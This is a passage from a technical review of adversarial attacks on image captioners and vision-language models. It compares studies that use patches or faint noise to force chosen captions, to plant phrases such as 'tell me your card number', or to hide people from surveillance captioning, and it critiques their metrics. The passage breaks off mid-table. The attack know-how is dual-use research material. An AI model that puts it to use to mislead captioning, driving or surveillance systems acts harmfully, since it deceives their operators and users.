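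Even if c were 10%, the three-patch success rate for "bottle" would fall only from 80% to (0.80 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 78%. The missing baseline therefore has little effect on the main result. It matters more for a weak attack, where a few photographs of real bottles could account for much of the reported success.

A second useful control would apply the perturbation for one word and count how often a different word appears in the captions. If the "balloon" pattern also produced "bottle" on many photographs, part of the "bottle" pattern's success would come from general disruption of the caption. The large differences in success between words suggest that this effect is small, but Parekh did not measure it.

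### VisInject: disruption without the target

In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) measured separately how often an attack changes a model's output and how often it puts the attacker's phrase in that output. They tested four small open vision-language models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2-VL-2B, DeepSeek-VL-1.3B and BLIP-2. The seven target phrases were two to seven words long and included "visit www.example.com" and "tell me your card number".

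The attack has two stages:

1. For each phrase, an optimiser adjusts an entire synthetic image to make a group of two, three or four models answer with that phrase. It draws a question at random from a list of 60 at each of 2,000 steps, so that the image does not depend on one wording.
2. A separate, previously trained network called AnyAttack reduces this image to a list of 768 numbers and converts them into faint noise. The attacker adds the noise to an ordinary photograph or screenshot, changing each colour value by at most 16 levels out of 255.

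Liu and Lao made a noise pattern for each combination of seven phrases and three groups of models, 21 in all, and added each pattern to seven pictures. They asked every model in the pattern's group 15 harmless questions, such as "Describe this image", about the clean and altered versions of each picture. The groups had two, three and four models, so this produced 7 × 7 × (2 + 3 + 4) × 15 = 6,615 pairs of replies.

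A similarity score measured how much the wording differed between the clean and attacked replies. The score was 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in both replies. An attacked reply that scored below 0.85 counted as disturbed. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, separately judged how much the content had changed and whether the attacked reply contained target material that the clean reply lacked.

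| Result | All four models (6,615 pairs) | Without BLIP-2 (4,410 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording disturbed | 66.4% | over 99% |
| Content substantially or completely changed | 46.6% | 70% |
| Any trace of the target | 0.756% (50 pairs) | 1.1% |
| The target or a close variant | 0.287% (19 pairs) | 0.43% |
| The target verbatim or nearly so | 0.030% (2 pairs) | 0.05% |

The last column is a recalculation. Liu and Lao report that the attack had no effect on BLIP-2 in any of its 2,205 pairs, and suggest that the narrow connection between its image encoder and language model may filter out the noise. But they note in their appendix that BLIP-2 repeated the question in its replies to both clean and attacked pictures. A reply that only repeats the question doesn't show whether the noise affected how the model processed the picture, so these pairs are weak evidence of robustness and are better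 left out.

Disturbed wording was 88 times as common as any trace of the target. That ratio overstates the gap in meaning, because the character score is sensitive to rephrasing. For example, "a dog on the grass" and "a dog on a lawn", from the first row of the invented captions, score only 0.67, which would count as disturbed. Using the judge's assessment of content instead lowers the ratio to 62, which is still very large. Liu and Lao do not report how often random noise of the same strength disturbs the replies.

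#### What the rare successes looked like

The two closest matches came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B with the web address as the target. Liu and Lao print one of them. The clean reply transcribed Python code from a screenshot, while the attacked reply described what looked like a web browser and included "http://www.example.com". The attacked reply is only a near match because it omits the word "visit".

An attack on a scanned shipping bill, with the target "tell me your card number", produced a close variant. The model called the bill a payment receipt and listed an account number and bank details. Other attacks left weaker traces, such as the word "PRESIDENT" in a picture's description when the target was a phrase about a rigged election.

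Some of these traces may not come from the target. A model that misreads a bill could easily mention an account number whatever phrase the attacker chose. Liu and Lao could check this in their existing data by counting payment terms in replies to the same bill under the other six targets, but they do not report such a count.

They also argue that successes cluster on screenshots and documents, where a web address or account number fits the content. Their totals give this only limited support, since traces of the target appeared in 0.77% of pairs for the four screenshots and documents and 0.74% for the three photographs. The printed examples of the stronger matches, though, come from documents and screenshots.

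The judge, DeepSeek, may have missed some successes. Liu and Lao compared its labels with those of Claude Opus 4.7 on 110 pairs. DeepSeek missed two of the three close variants and two of the six weaker traces that Claude identified, but it never labelled a target as present when Claude labelled it absent. Liu and Lao call this a check against a human labeller, although both judges were language models. Even if the true rate of traces were three times the measured rate, it would be only about 2%.

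#### Why this is no direct test of CaptionFool

VisInject spreads faint noise over the whole picture, while CaptionFool changes only a few squares, probably altering each pixel much more. A failure under VisInject's limit is therefore weak evidence of what a strong patch can do.

VisInject's second stage also removes part of the target information. AnyAttack's network was not trained to preserve a particular phrase, and any information missing from its list of 768 numbers cannot reach the final picture. Liu and Lao cite this as one reason "account number" replaced "card number". CaptionFool has no such step because it optimises the final pixels directly for the target caption. Liu and Lao do not report how often the first-stage images alone produced the phrases, so their results cannot show how much information the second stage lost.

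The targets also differ in how well they fit the prompt. "A balloon" is an ordinary caption, but "Tell me your card number" is an odd answer to "Describe this image", so the attack has to overcome the model's strong tendency to give a description.

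## Patches that can be moved, printed and filmed

CaptionFool relies on exact pixel values in fixed squares of BLIP's grid, and Parekh reports no test with shifted, cropped, rescaled or printed images. Someone who holds a printed pattern up to a camera cannot control where it lands on the grid, how large it appears or how bright it looks, so the success of a printed attack would depend on how well it tolerates these changes.

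### What a small shift does to a token patch

The encoder learns separate weights for each pixel position within a square, so if the pattern moves by one pixel, the encoder multiplies each pixel value by the weights for the neighbouring position.

Suppose a square has four pixels in a row, with weights 1, −1, 1 and −1. An attacker fills it with the values 1, 0, 1 and 0, which gives a weighted sum of 2. If the pattern then moves one pixel to the right, a pixel of the photograph with a value of 0.5 enters on the left. The square now holds 0.5, 1, 0 and 1, and the sum is −1.5, so the shift has reversed the effect. A shift disrupts coarser patterns less. With weights of 1, 1, −1 and −1 and pixel values of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the same shift reduces the sum from 2 to 0.5 but keeps it positive.

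Cropping both moves and stretches the pattern. If a website trims 16 pixels from the left edge of a 384-pixel-wide picture and BLIP's software stretches the rest back to full width, an altered square that began at column 192 begins at about column 184. The square is also slightly wider, and the grid line at column 192 cuts it in half. Each half enters the encoder in a different token, mixed with pixels from the photograph.

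Gu and colleagues measured how shifting an adversarial square affects image classifiers. They optimised one square for each photograph, aligned it with the grid, and then moved it without optimising it again. The table gives the share of photographs that the classifier mislabelled.

| Shift in one direction | DeiT-small | DeiT-tiny | ResNet-50 (convolutional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 63.3% | 30.6% |
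| 1 pixel | 0.27% | 2.54% | 0.06% |
| 16 pixels | 8.43% | 29.15% | 0.31% |
| 32 pixels | 4.26% | 18.19% | 0.48% |

Shifting the pattern by one pixel destroyed the attack. When the shift was 16 pixels, which puts the pattern exactly over the next token patch, the attack partly recovered on the transformers but not on the convolutional network. On DeiT-small, the realigned pattern kept less than one seventh of its original success rate, although Gu and colleagues call it highly effective. At the new location, the position embedding is different and the pattern covers a different part of the photograph.

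Larger patches were also sensitive to how far they were moved. Gu and colleagues repeated the test with patches 112 pixels wide, which covered a quarter of the image. After a shift of 4 pixels, the patches fooled DeiT-small on only 5.25% of photographs, compared with 34.5% after a shift of 16 pixels.

Misalignment weakens a patch much less if the attacker optimises the patch off the grid from the start. When Gu and colleagues placed a square at a random position off the grid and optimised it there, it still fooled DeiT-small on 47.9% of photographs. The transformer is therefore vulnerable to patches that straddle its grid, but a pattern optimised for one alignment rarely works at another.

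These attacks were made for single photographs and aimed at any wrong label, so their percentages do not apply to CaptionFool. But CaptionFool's pattern would probably stop working if it were shifted, because the optimisation never moves the squares.

### Who can deliver exact pixels

An attacker who controls the image file can meet CaptionFool's requirements. If a service passes uploads to BLIP unchanged, the attacker can upload a picture that is 384 by 384 pixels, so resizing won't alter it. A known, fixed crop is only a minor obstacle, because the attacker can include it in the optimisation.

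An attacker who has broken into the software between a camera and the captioning model could also add the stored pattern to every frame after resizing. A universal perturbation is especially useful for this because it doesn't have to be recomputed as the scene changes. However, an attacker with this much access might find it simpler to replace the picture or edit the caption.

A person in front of the camera cannot meet CaptionFool's requirements, because its squares have fixed places in the frame, not in the scene. They would have to stay at the same points in the image as the camera turned. CaptionFool also adds its perturbation to the photograph's pixels, whereas a sticker covers whatever is behind it. An ordinary uploader faces a similar problem if the service crops or rescales pictures by amounts they can't predict.

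### Training a patch to survive movement

The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, which Brown and colleagues used for their toaster sticker. The attacker looks for the pasted patch p that minimises

E[L(A(p, x, l, t), S)].

Here A applies a random transformation t to the patch, such as a rotation or a change of brightness, then pastes it into photograph x at location l. L is the loss for the target S, and E is the average over photographs, locations and transformations. In practice, the attacker draws new random values at each step and updates the patch using the resulting gradient.

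Fine details that help at one alignment and hurt at another tend to cancel out over many steps, leaving features that work at most alignments. Gu and colleagues saw a sign of this in their patches. They could not recognise any object in a pattern optimised for one photograph and one position, but they could make out the target object or parts of it when they optimised a pattern over many photographs and positions.

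A movable patch may be able to force only some of CaptionFool's targets. It could exaggerate the shape of a balloon, but "eschew" doesn't name an object with a shape, and the pattern that produced that word may depend on exact alignment.

*Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (Shao, 2023) showed that a universal patch can make a vision transformer output a chosen label wherever the patch is placed in the image. Shao trained a small convolutional network to turn random noise into a patch, pasted the patch at a random place in each photograph, and updated the network using the output of the classifier, which stayed fixed.

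| Patch width | Share of 224-pixel image | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 pixels | 4.6% | 6.7% | 2.7% |
| 64 pixels | 8.2% | 69.6% | 64.3% |
| 80 pixels | 12.8% | 97.1% | 88.7% |

A 48-pixel patch completely covers at least four token patches wherever it is placed, and an 80-pixel patch covers at least 16. The 48-pixel patch rarely worked, even though it covered nearly four times as large a share of the image as CaptionFool's seven squares. The tasks differ, but this result suggests that a movable version of CaptionFool would need considerably more than 1.2% of the image.

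Shao also printed patches on ordinary paper, placed them beside objects and photographed them with a phone. ViT-B/16 gave the target label in the published examples, including some taken with the camera tilted or the sheet bent. Shao gives no success rate for the photographs.

### How CAPatch forces a sentence

Zhang and colleagues designed CAPatch for a scenario in which an intruder wears a printed patch in view of a surveillance camera. If software captions the video and nobody watches it, "a man is opening the door" might be logged as "a bird is flying over a body of water". The researchers attacked three captioning models with recurrent decoders. Show-Attend-and-Tell and SCST use a convolutional encoder that divides the picture into a regular grid. Bottom-up Top-down (Up-Down) uses the object detector Faster R-CNN, and its decoder receives information only from the regions the detector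 selects.

The first patches tried attacked only the convolutional encoder, by making it classify pictures as a bus or a bird. The word "bus" appeared in 40.4% of Show-Attend-and-Tell's captions and "bird" in 32.1%, but words for people disappeared from only about 11%. One caption read "A horse is eating a large bird in the grass." A patch that only looks like a bird therefore tends to add a bird to the described scene and leave the rest in place.

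CAPatch therefore optimises for the whole sentence, using a weighted sum of four losses.

The caption loss is nearly the same as Show-and-Fool's logit loss, and stops falling once the target word's raw score leads by 1.

The attention loss rewards the patch when the decoder attends to it, but only for words that depend on the picture, such as "bird", "flying" and "water". The decoder predicts words such as "a" and "of" mostly from the preceding text. The reward also stops once the patch receives 35% of the attention for a word. Zhang and colleagues show why with one photograph. Without the attention loss, the caption was "A man is flying a kite in the water." With a suitable amount, it matched the target, and with too much, it became "A bird is flying over a bird." Parekh does not mention a cap for CaptionFool's attention loss.

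The detection loss applies only to Up-Down. Its three terms make the detector more likely to propose regions centred on the patch, make the resulting boxes cover more of the patch, and raise the detector's confidence in boxes that cover over 70% of it. Without this loss, the detector might never pass the patch to the decoder. In a published example, the loss raised the number of boxes containing the patch from two to four.

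The fourth term, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Printers and cameras blur fine detail, so a pattern that depends on it would not survive printing and filming.

Zhang and colleagues trained each patch on 5,000 COCO photographs, randomly varying its location, size, rotation, brightness and contrast. They made 18 patches, one for each combination of six target sentences and three models, and tested them on 5,000 other photographs.

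### What CAPatch counted as success

CAPatch has two goals. In a caption makeover, the model outputs a completely irrelevant caption. In keyword hiding, it leaves out an important word. The keyword-hiding tests used 11 words for people, such as "man" and "girls". Zhang and colleagues describe both goals only in words and give no rule for scoring a caption. For the makeover, they also write of producing a chosen caption, a stricter goal than producing an irrelevant one.

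The results suggest the stricter reading, in which a caption had to be close to the target sentence to count as a makeover. In one set of video frames of a man wearing the patch, no caption mentioned a person, but only 16% of the frames counted as makeovers. Captions that ignore the only person in view would mostly be irrelevant to the scene, so if irrelevance were enough, the share would probably have been much higher. It is unclear whether the caption had to match the target word for word.

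### Results on digital photographs

With a patch 150 pixels wide covering 6.25% of a 600-pixel picture, the reported makeover rates averaged 88.9% on Show-Attend-and-Tell, 84.8% on SCST and 65.3% on Up-Down. The 88.9% appears to be a mistake, because the six individual rates for that model average 90.3%. The overall average of 80.1% that Zhang and colleagues report is also consistent with 90.3%.

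The attack's success rate depended on the target sentence, as CaptionFool's did when it used few patches. "A cat is sitting on a wooden bench" succeeded on 98.4% of photographs with Show-Attend-and-Tell, while a sentence about two elephants succeeded on only 41.7% with Up-Down.

Size mattered even more. These are the makeover rates for the sentence about a bird over water.

| Patch width | Share of image | Show-Attend-and-Tell | SCST | Up-Down |
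|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels | 2.8% | 25.4% | 50.9% | 16.2% |
| 150 pixels | 6.25% | 87.8% | 90.2% | 72.5% |
| 200 pixels | 11.1% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 89.1% |

On the two grid-based models, the patch worked about equally well anywhere in the picture. On Up-Down it worked best near the centre, because its detector uses fewer candidate regions near the edges and a central patch is more likely to hide the main object.

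The rest of the photograph also affected the result. With a 120-pixel patch on SCST, the makeover rate was 87.5% when the largest object filled less than a tenth of the picture and 42.9% when it filled more than nine tenths. Up-Down was instead sensitive to the number of objects. Its rate with a 150-pixel patch fell from 69.5% for pictures with at most three objects to 37.1% for those with 30 or more, because each extra region competes with the patch for the decoder's attention. These results are direct evidence that a universal patch has to influence the caption more than the rest of the picture does.

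Training with random transformations made the patches somewhat tolerant of changes in distance and angle. When Zhang and colleagues shrank a 150-pixel patch to 120 pixels, which removes 36% of its area, it still achieved a makeover on more than 54% of photographs. Patches wider than 140 pixels kept makeover rates above 80% when rotated by 10 degrees.

#### The comparison with earlier losses

Zhang and colleagues also trained universal patches using two earlier methods for attacking single photographs. Show-and-Fool's method produced no makeovers on any of the three models. The structured margin method of Xu and colleagues produced makeovers at rates of 9.7% on Show-Attend-and-Tell, 29.9% on SCST and 22.5% on Up-Down.

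The zero for Show-and-Fool is puzzling, because its logit loss is almost the same as CAPatch's caption loss. The detection loss cannot explain the gap on Show-Attend-and-Tell and SCST, which have no detector. The gap might come from the attention loss, the optimiser, the random transformations, or Show-and-Fool's penalty for visible changes, if Zhang and colleagues kept it. They do not report success rates with each part of CAPatch removed in turn, so we cannot tell from the comparison which of these differences matters.

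It also does not show that an ordinary caption loss is useless for universal attacks. CaptionFool uses one to force words into the captions of most photographs, and its attention loss may contribute little.

### Printed and worn

For the physical test, Zhang and colleagues printed the bird patch on paper 30 centimetres wide and attached it to four men in different clothes. They filmed each man with an iPhone 12 while he raised and lowered his arms. The patch filled about 5% of the frame. Each video lasted five seconds, or 150 frames, and SCST captioned every frame.

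| Video resolution | Caption makeover | Words for people hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 360p | 16.7% | 76.8% |
| 480p | 68.9% | 86.5% |
| 720p | 90.2% | 98.8% |
| 1080p | 94.5% | 100% |
| 4K | 95.4% | 100% |
| Average | 73.1% | 92.4% |

The overall makeover rate was 73.1%. Makeovers nearly always succeeded at high resolution but often failed at low resolution, where the camera loses the patch's detail. Hiding the person was easier, except with the man in a dark blue jacket at 360p, where the rate was 9.3%.

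The patch also worked with other cameras, in dim light and at different distances. Two surveillance cameras gave makeover rates of 96.3% and 98.9%. In a nearly dark hallway (2 lux), the rate was 78.7%, compared with 93% or more in four brighter places. The rate stayed above 80% as a volunteer walked towards the camera from 2.9 metres away, where the patch filled 2.9% of the frame, to 0.9 metres. A longer lens extended the range to 8.7 metres.

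The attack on Up-Down succeeded more often in the physical test than in the digital one, at 91.8% against 72.5% for the same sentence. This is probably because the test conditions differed, not because printing strengthened the patch. The videos showed one man at a time, facing the camera, while the digital test used 5,000 varied photographs and pasted the patch in random places.

The frame count also overstates the evidence for the physical rates. Consecutive frames of one video are nearly identical, so the 600 frames at 1080p are closer to four observations than to 600. They are convincing evidence that a printed patch can work, but they don't establish how often it would work on other people in other places.

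### CAPatch beside CaptionFool

CaptionFool's 94% and CAPatch's 65 to 90% don't establish that BLIP is easier to attack than the older models, because the two studies differ in too many ways.

| | CAPatch | CaptionFool |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Three captioners with recurrent decoders | BLIP |
| Altered area | One square, 6.25% of the image | Seven token patches, 1.2% |
| Position | Anywhere in the picture | Fixed on the model's grid |
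| Target | A sentence of 8 to 10 words | One term in a fixed template |
| Probable test of success | Caption close to the target sentence | Target word appears in the caption |
| Photographs used to compute it | 5,000 | 15 or 20 |
| Photographs used to test it | 5,000 | 50 |
| Printed and filmed | Yes | No |

CAPatch had a harder task than CaptionFool because it had to force most of a sentence and work from any position. Both requirements would lower its success rate even if the models were equally vulnerable. However, CAPatch could alter about five times as much of the picture, which would raise its success rate. Nobody has measured how large these effects are on the same model.

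A fair comparison would run both attacks on BLIP, with the same altered area and target sentences, and score every caption for both the target word and the full target sentence. Moving CaptionFool's squares by a few pixels in the same test would show how much of its efficiency depends on alignment.

### Realistic appearance and placement

Two papers from AAAI 2026, an AI research conference, present attacks on newer vision-language models that use patches meant to look like part of the scene. Both attacks optimise a patch for a particular picture, so neither is universal.

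In *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Chen and Hu made their patch from a picture of a real object, such as a cat or dog, changing each colour value by at most 16 levels out of 255. One loss makes the patch share more information with the areas around it. Another makes its mix of coarse and fine detail resemble that of the rest of the image, partly by comparing how the two respond to image compression. During training, they rotated the patch by up to 30 degrees, resized it by up to 15%, bent it as cloth bends, and varied the lighting and camera position.

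The attacker sees only the model's text replies and may send up to 10,000 queries. On digital COCO pictures, with "I don't know" as the target, the exact-match rate was 87.5% on LLaVA-1.5 and 86.6% on BLIP-2. Starting from a natural picture instead of noise lowered the rate only slightly. On LLaVA-1.5, patches that began as noise reached 88.2%, compared with 86.8% for those that began as a picture of a cat and 87.5% for a dog.

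At each step of the search, the attack tries small random changes and scores each one +1 if the reply is similar enough to the target and −1 if it is not. Until at least one change passes the threshold, all the scores are −1 and do not indicate a direction. Liu and colleagues do not explain how the search gets past this stage, which makes the high success rates harder to interpret.

*PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) addresses where to place a patch. The target was a driving system that uses a general-purpose model to describe its surroundings, and the patch was meant to make the model report a stop sign. The attack first divided a street scene into labelled regions and used GPT-4o to pick one that could plausibly hold a patch. It then adjusted the patch's outline within that region and shrank the patch to about 1% of the picture.

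GPT-4o reported the stop sign in 40.3% of the digital scenes. When Guo and colleagues used a fixed square instead of adjusting the patch's outline, the rate fell only to 37.9%. Refining the shape therefore adds little to the patch's success, though a realistic location may help an attacker place it in the street.

The patch must also be faint, because each colour value may differ from the original scene by at most 16 levels. To print such a patch, the attacker would have to reproduce the surface behind it almost exactly, in the right light and from the right angle. Guo and colleagues tried 10 real scenes and show one in which the attack worked, but they do not report a success rate.

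Liu and colleagues offer example pictures as evidence that their printed patches are imperceptible, and Guo and colleagues use automatic measures of image quality. Neither paper reports asking people whether they noticed the patches.

### Has anyone printed a patch against a transformer captioner?

Liu and colleagues printed their patches, pasted them onto real objects and surfaces, and took 100 photographs. They tested four models, including BLIP-2, whose image encoder and language model are both transformers. Captioning was one of their three tasks. When the target text was "I don't know", BLIP-2's exact-match rate on the photographs was 73.1%, about 13 points lower than on digital images. For "I want to destroy the whole world together", it was 70.7%.

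These rates are averages across captioning, image classification and question answering, so they do not show how often the printed patch forced a caption. "I don't know" is also a more natural reply to a question than to a request for a description.

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, made a universal patch for infrared cameras from cooling material arranged in curved lines. The wearer hides it under an outer garment, where an infrared camera can still detect it. Hu and colleagues filmed the patch indoors and outdoors from about 6 to 13 metres away. The models they tested for captioning included BLIP-2. The patch only makes a model's output less accurate; they did not try to produce a chosen caption.

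Two other papers use the word "physical" but did not test printed patches. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) shone a triangle of light onto real scenes. In one example, a model described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a sink, but the paper gives no success rate for captions. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) trained universal patches to stop small vision-language models from locating people, but added all the patches to the images digitally.

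A printed, universal patch that makes a transformer captioner write a chosen sentence would combine what these studies achieved separately. CAPatch did this with recurrent decoders, and Zhang and colleagues left transformer decoders to future work. Shao's results suggest that a vision transformer's grid would not stop such a patch from working if it were large enough. None of these studies tested one on BLIP.

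## Whether the attack reaches other and newer models

Parekh tested CaptionFool only on BLIP and leaves open whether it works on newer models, such as BLIP-2 and GPT-4V. The study's only test of "transferability" applied patterns computed on Flickr photographs to COCO photographs, with BLIP captioning both. Parekh describes the faint noise of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues as "doubly universal" because it worked on unseen images and on other networks, but tested CaptionFool only on unseen images.

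If a captioner's developers have published its weights, an attacker can compute a new patch on that model and doesn't need one that transfers from another. For a closed model, the attacker has to reuse a patch made on an open model or search for one by sending images and reading the captions.

### What a pattern needs in order to transfer

CaptionFool's squares fit BLIP's 24 by 24 grid, and many newer models use a different grid. At its usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, BLIP-2 divides a picture into a 16 by 16 grid. One of BLIP's squares would then cover at most 44% of a BLIP-2 square, and a BLIP-2 grid line would cut through every third column of BLIP's squares. Shrinking the picture also blends neighbouring pixels. LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023, uses a 24 by 24 grid, so the squares would line up. This makes it convenient for testing transfer, because misalignment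 could not explain a failure.

The two encoders must also respond to the pattern in similar ways. *When Robots Obey the Patch* gives a simple mathematical account of this, developed for robot-control models. Let f₁(x) be the features that the attacker's own model computes for image x, and f₂(x) the features of another model. Suppose that

f₂(x) = f₁(x)W + e(x),

where W is a matrix that stays the same for all images and e(x) is whatever the matrix fails to capture. Subtracting this equation for the clean image from the same equation for the patched image gives the shift in the second model's features, Δ₂ = Δ₁W + (change in e). If the change in e is never longer than ε, then

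‖Δ₂‖ ≥ σ‖Δ₁‖ − ε,

where σ is the smallest factor by which W can scale the length of a vector. A large enough shift in the attacker's model therefore guarantees some shift in the other one, provided that σ is not close to zero.

The formula guarantees a minimum size for the shift but not its direction, which helps explain why disruption transfers more easily than a chosen caption. Suppose W leaves vectors unchanged, so σ is 1, and a pattern moves the first model's features 10 units, exactly to the point that produces "balloon". If ε is 6, the second model's features move at least 4 units. If a shift of 3 units is enough to spoil a caption, the pattern will spoil it. But the features may land as much as 6 units from the "balloon" point, so the targeted attack can fail if the decoder writes the word only when they are within 3 units.

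In the robot study, a single linear map explained about 65% of the variance in the other model's features, and the unexplained 35% or so could account for such misses. A map that fits ordinary images may also fit adversarial patterns poorly, because these patterns can produce feature values that photographs rarely do.

Finally, the second decoder has to turn those features into the same word. A pattern that resembles a balloon might carry over, since any captioner must link the look of balloons to the word. The pattern for "eschew" has no such shared basis and probably depends on peculiarities of BLIP's weights. BLIP-2 also condenses its encoder's output into 32 vectors before passing it to the language model, and Liu and Lao's faint noise had no observed effect on it. A captioner that writes several hundred words could also describe the altered squares as blocks of noise and then describe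 the rest of the scene.

### Transfer between older captioners

CAPatch, the printed patch, is the closest precedent because Zhang and colleagues measured how well patches disrupted captions and how well they produced a chosen sentence. They transferred patches between eight captioning models, four with a ResNet-101 encoder and four with a Faster R-CNN encoder. Within each group, the models differed in the design or training of their recurrent decoder. The target caption was "A black dog holding a frisbee in its mouth", and the patch covered 6.25% of the picture.

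The table compares the transfer results with the results for the same sentence on the models the patches were made for. The middle column shows averages over three of the eight models.

| Result | On the patch's own model | On other models with the same type of encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Caption replaced | 90.3% | 31.3% |
| Words for people hidden | 92.3% | 70.1% |

When the decoder or its training changed, the patch produced the chosen sentence 59 percentage points less often, but hid people only 22 points less often. Replacing a caption is harder to transfer because the new decoder must make nearly the same sequence of choices as the original model, while hiding a person only requires it to write something else.

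Zhang and colleagues report no transfer between the two types of encoder because, they say, features carry over poorly from one to the other. Moving from BLIP to a current model changes both the encoder and the decoder, so their 31.3% is more likely to overstate than understate what CaptionFool would achieve with a whole target sentence. A single target word is an easier goal and might transfer more often.

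CaptionFool suggests that an attacker could improve transfer by training one patch on several models together, but does not test this. The idea fits its method well because the loss already sums over photographs and could also sum over models. That would favour patterns that do not depend on any one model's peculiarities.

### HardPatch: an attack that only reads replies

Ai and colleagues avoid the need for transfer by running their search on the model they attack. Their attack, HardPatch, used only BLIP-2's text output to raise the similarity between the model's captions and the target "Unknown" from 0.436 to 0.833. It is allowed to alter four squares covering about 8% of the picture, and they state that each colour value changes by at most 16 levels out of 255.

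A control supports the claim that HardPatch's pattern itself matters and that the attack does more than cover up the main object. Blanking out the chosen squares, without adding any adversarial pattern, gave BLIP-2 an average similarity of only 0.463 over captioning, classification and question answering, compared with 0.841 for the full attack.

#### Similarity is not success

Ai and colleagues count a targeted attack as successful only if the output exactly matches the target text, but their main results are similarity scores. The search stops once the similarity passes 0.8 or it has used all four squares. An average of 0.833 is consistent with most outputs having barely passed that threshold.

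The average score of 0.833 barely narrows down the rate of exact matches. An exact match scores 1, so if the other photographs scored at least the clean average of 0.436, at most (0.833 − 0.436) / (1 − 0.436), or 70%, could be exact matches. The same average is also possible with no exact matches.

HardPatch also reached fairly high scores on models newer than BLIP-2. On ImageNet pictures, the similarity was 0.814 for Qwen2-VL, 0.798 for InternVL, 0.772 for Claude 3.5 and 0.759 for GPT-4V. Newer models have since replaced all four. These scores come without clean baselines, so they do not show how far the attack moved each model's output.

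It is also unclear how many queries such an attack takes. The paper's settings are 100 steps per square and 200 random changes per step. If every change needs its own query, that is 20,000 queries for one square and 80,000 for four. Elsewhere, the paper gives a total of 100 to 300 runs of the model. On a paid service, the higher figures would make the cost substantial rather than trivial, and an operator would be far more likely to notice tens of thousands of near-identical pictures.

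The comparison with rival attacks has a similar problem. Ai and colleagues say it used a limit of 8 levels, but HardPatch's COCO scores there equal its averages from the main experiment, where the limit was 16. Part of HardPatch's lead over the rival attacks may come from the looser limit.

#### Why the universal version did worse

Ai and colleagues built the universal version of HardPatch by averaging each square's sensitivity over the whole test set, then optimising one set of squares for all pictures and prompts. It did worse than patterns computed separately for each picture. They argue that this is because the sensitive areas differ between pictures.

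The same variation applies to CaptionFool, which still forced its target words into the captions of most photographs. The two results are compatible because HardPatch works under a stated limit of 16 levels, while CaptionFool probably changes its pixels far more. A strong pattern can draw attention to places that did not matter to the caption before, so it depends less on where the subject is than a faint pattern, which has to exploit places that already matter.

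CaptionFool also gets much more information from each step than a random search that queries BLIP-2. A backward pass through BLIP shows how each of 5,376 colour values affects the loss, while a query to BLIP-2 shows only whether a random change to all the values at once brought the reply closer to the target. Random search is even harder when one pattern has to work on many pictures, because a change that helps with some often hurts with others.

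CaptionFool also has two smaller advantages. Its squares line up with the model's token patches, whereas HardPatch's 7 by 7 division does not follow the model's grid. And it has to work on only one task, while the universal HardPatch has to produce the same text for captioning, classification and question answering.

A fair comparison would run both methods on BLIP, with the same squares, the target "a balloon" and one pattern for all photographs. This would mean computing each pattern with gradients and with queries, each time with and without a limit of 16 levels. The patterns would then be tested on new photographs to measure how often the target word appears, how often the whole caption matches, and how similar the other captions are to the target. HardPatch's difficulty would come from the faintness of its pattern if removing the limit made most of the difference, or from the search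 if using gradients did.

### Pandora's Box: one pasted patch built from queries

In *Pandora's Box* (2024), Liu, Yang and colleagues built a universal patch for large vision-language models, again using only the models' text replies. They tested LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo and BLIP-2 on captioning, classification and question answering. The patch is 64 pixels wide and covers about 8% of the area of a picture 224 pixels wide. As in CaptionFool, its position is the same in every picture, but it covers a connected area.

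The search begins with random patterns at random positions and keeps the best combination. It then adds many small random changes to the patch. Each change gets a vote of +1 if the average similarity to the target across the three tasks exceeds 0.55, and −1 otherwise. The votes determine the direction of the next update.

Liu and colleagues also vary the weight of each update according to d, the rise in the average vote since the previous step. The weight is eᵈ if d is positive and ln(d + 3) otherwise. A rise of 0.5 gives a weight of 1.65, a fall of 0.5 gives 0.92, and the largest possible fall, from +1 to −1, gives zero. If every change gets a vote of +1, the method divides the weight by 5. This weighting raised the similarity for LLaVA-1.5's captions of COCO photographs from 0.679 to 0.812, compared with 0.479 for clean pictures.

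The method used 500 pictures and 70,000 queries, which took about five hours on one graphics processor. Liu and colleagues give a limit on visible change of 16 levels out of 255. Because they apply it to the starting pattern, and the patch replaces whatever lies beneath it, the limit does not describe how much the finished patch stands out.

#### Which texts the patch could approach

Unlike HardPatch, this study includes targets that read like captions. The table gives the similarity for LLaVA-1.5's captions of generated images.

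| Target text | Similarity with the patch |
|---|---|
| "The view from the top of a hill overlooking the mountains" | 0.843 |
| "A beautiful bird with a black and white color in snow" | 0.842 |
| "A photo of a cat" | 0.841 |
| "I cannot answer" | 0.835 |
| "Unknown" | 0.806 |
| "I hate people" | 0.710 |

The score for "a photo of a cat" is the most relevant one here because that caption is close to CaptionFool's template. However, the score has no clean baseline. An ordinary caption such as "a photo of a dog" is already more similar to "a photo of a cat" than to "Unknown", so the score may overstate the patch's effect.

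Three targets that named violence or self-harm scored between 0.694 and 0.770. Liu and colleagues attribute these lower scores to restraints in the models. CaptionFool changed seven squares and did not have this difficulty getting BLIP to produce offensive words. BLIP's decoder learned to write captions and was never trained to refuse harmful requests, whereas LLaVA-1.5 writes with a language model that developers had tuned for conversation.

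Liu and colleagues chose similarity because, they argue, exact matches give too little guidance to a search that uses only text. One comparison does use a success rate, adopted from an earlier attack called CroPA. On OpenFlamingo, an open version of Flamingo, the universal patch succeeded on 51% of captions and 84% of answers to questions. CroPA, which has access to the model's weights, succeeded on 34% of captions and 92% of answers. An attack can evidently reach an average similarity of about 0.8 and still fail on half the pictures.

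#### Moving the patch to other models

Liu and colleagues then tested patches on models they had not used in the search. These are the captioning scores for the target "Unknown", again on generated pictures.

| Patch made for | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | Flamingo | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.453 | 0.441 | 0.464 | 0.425 |
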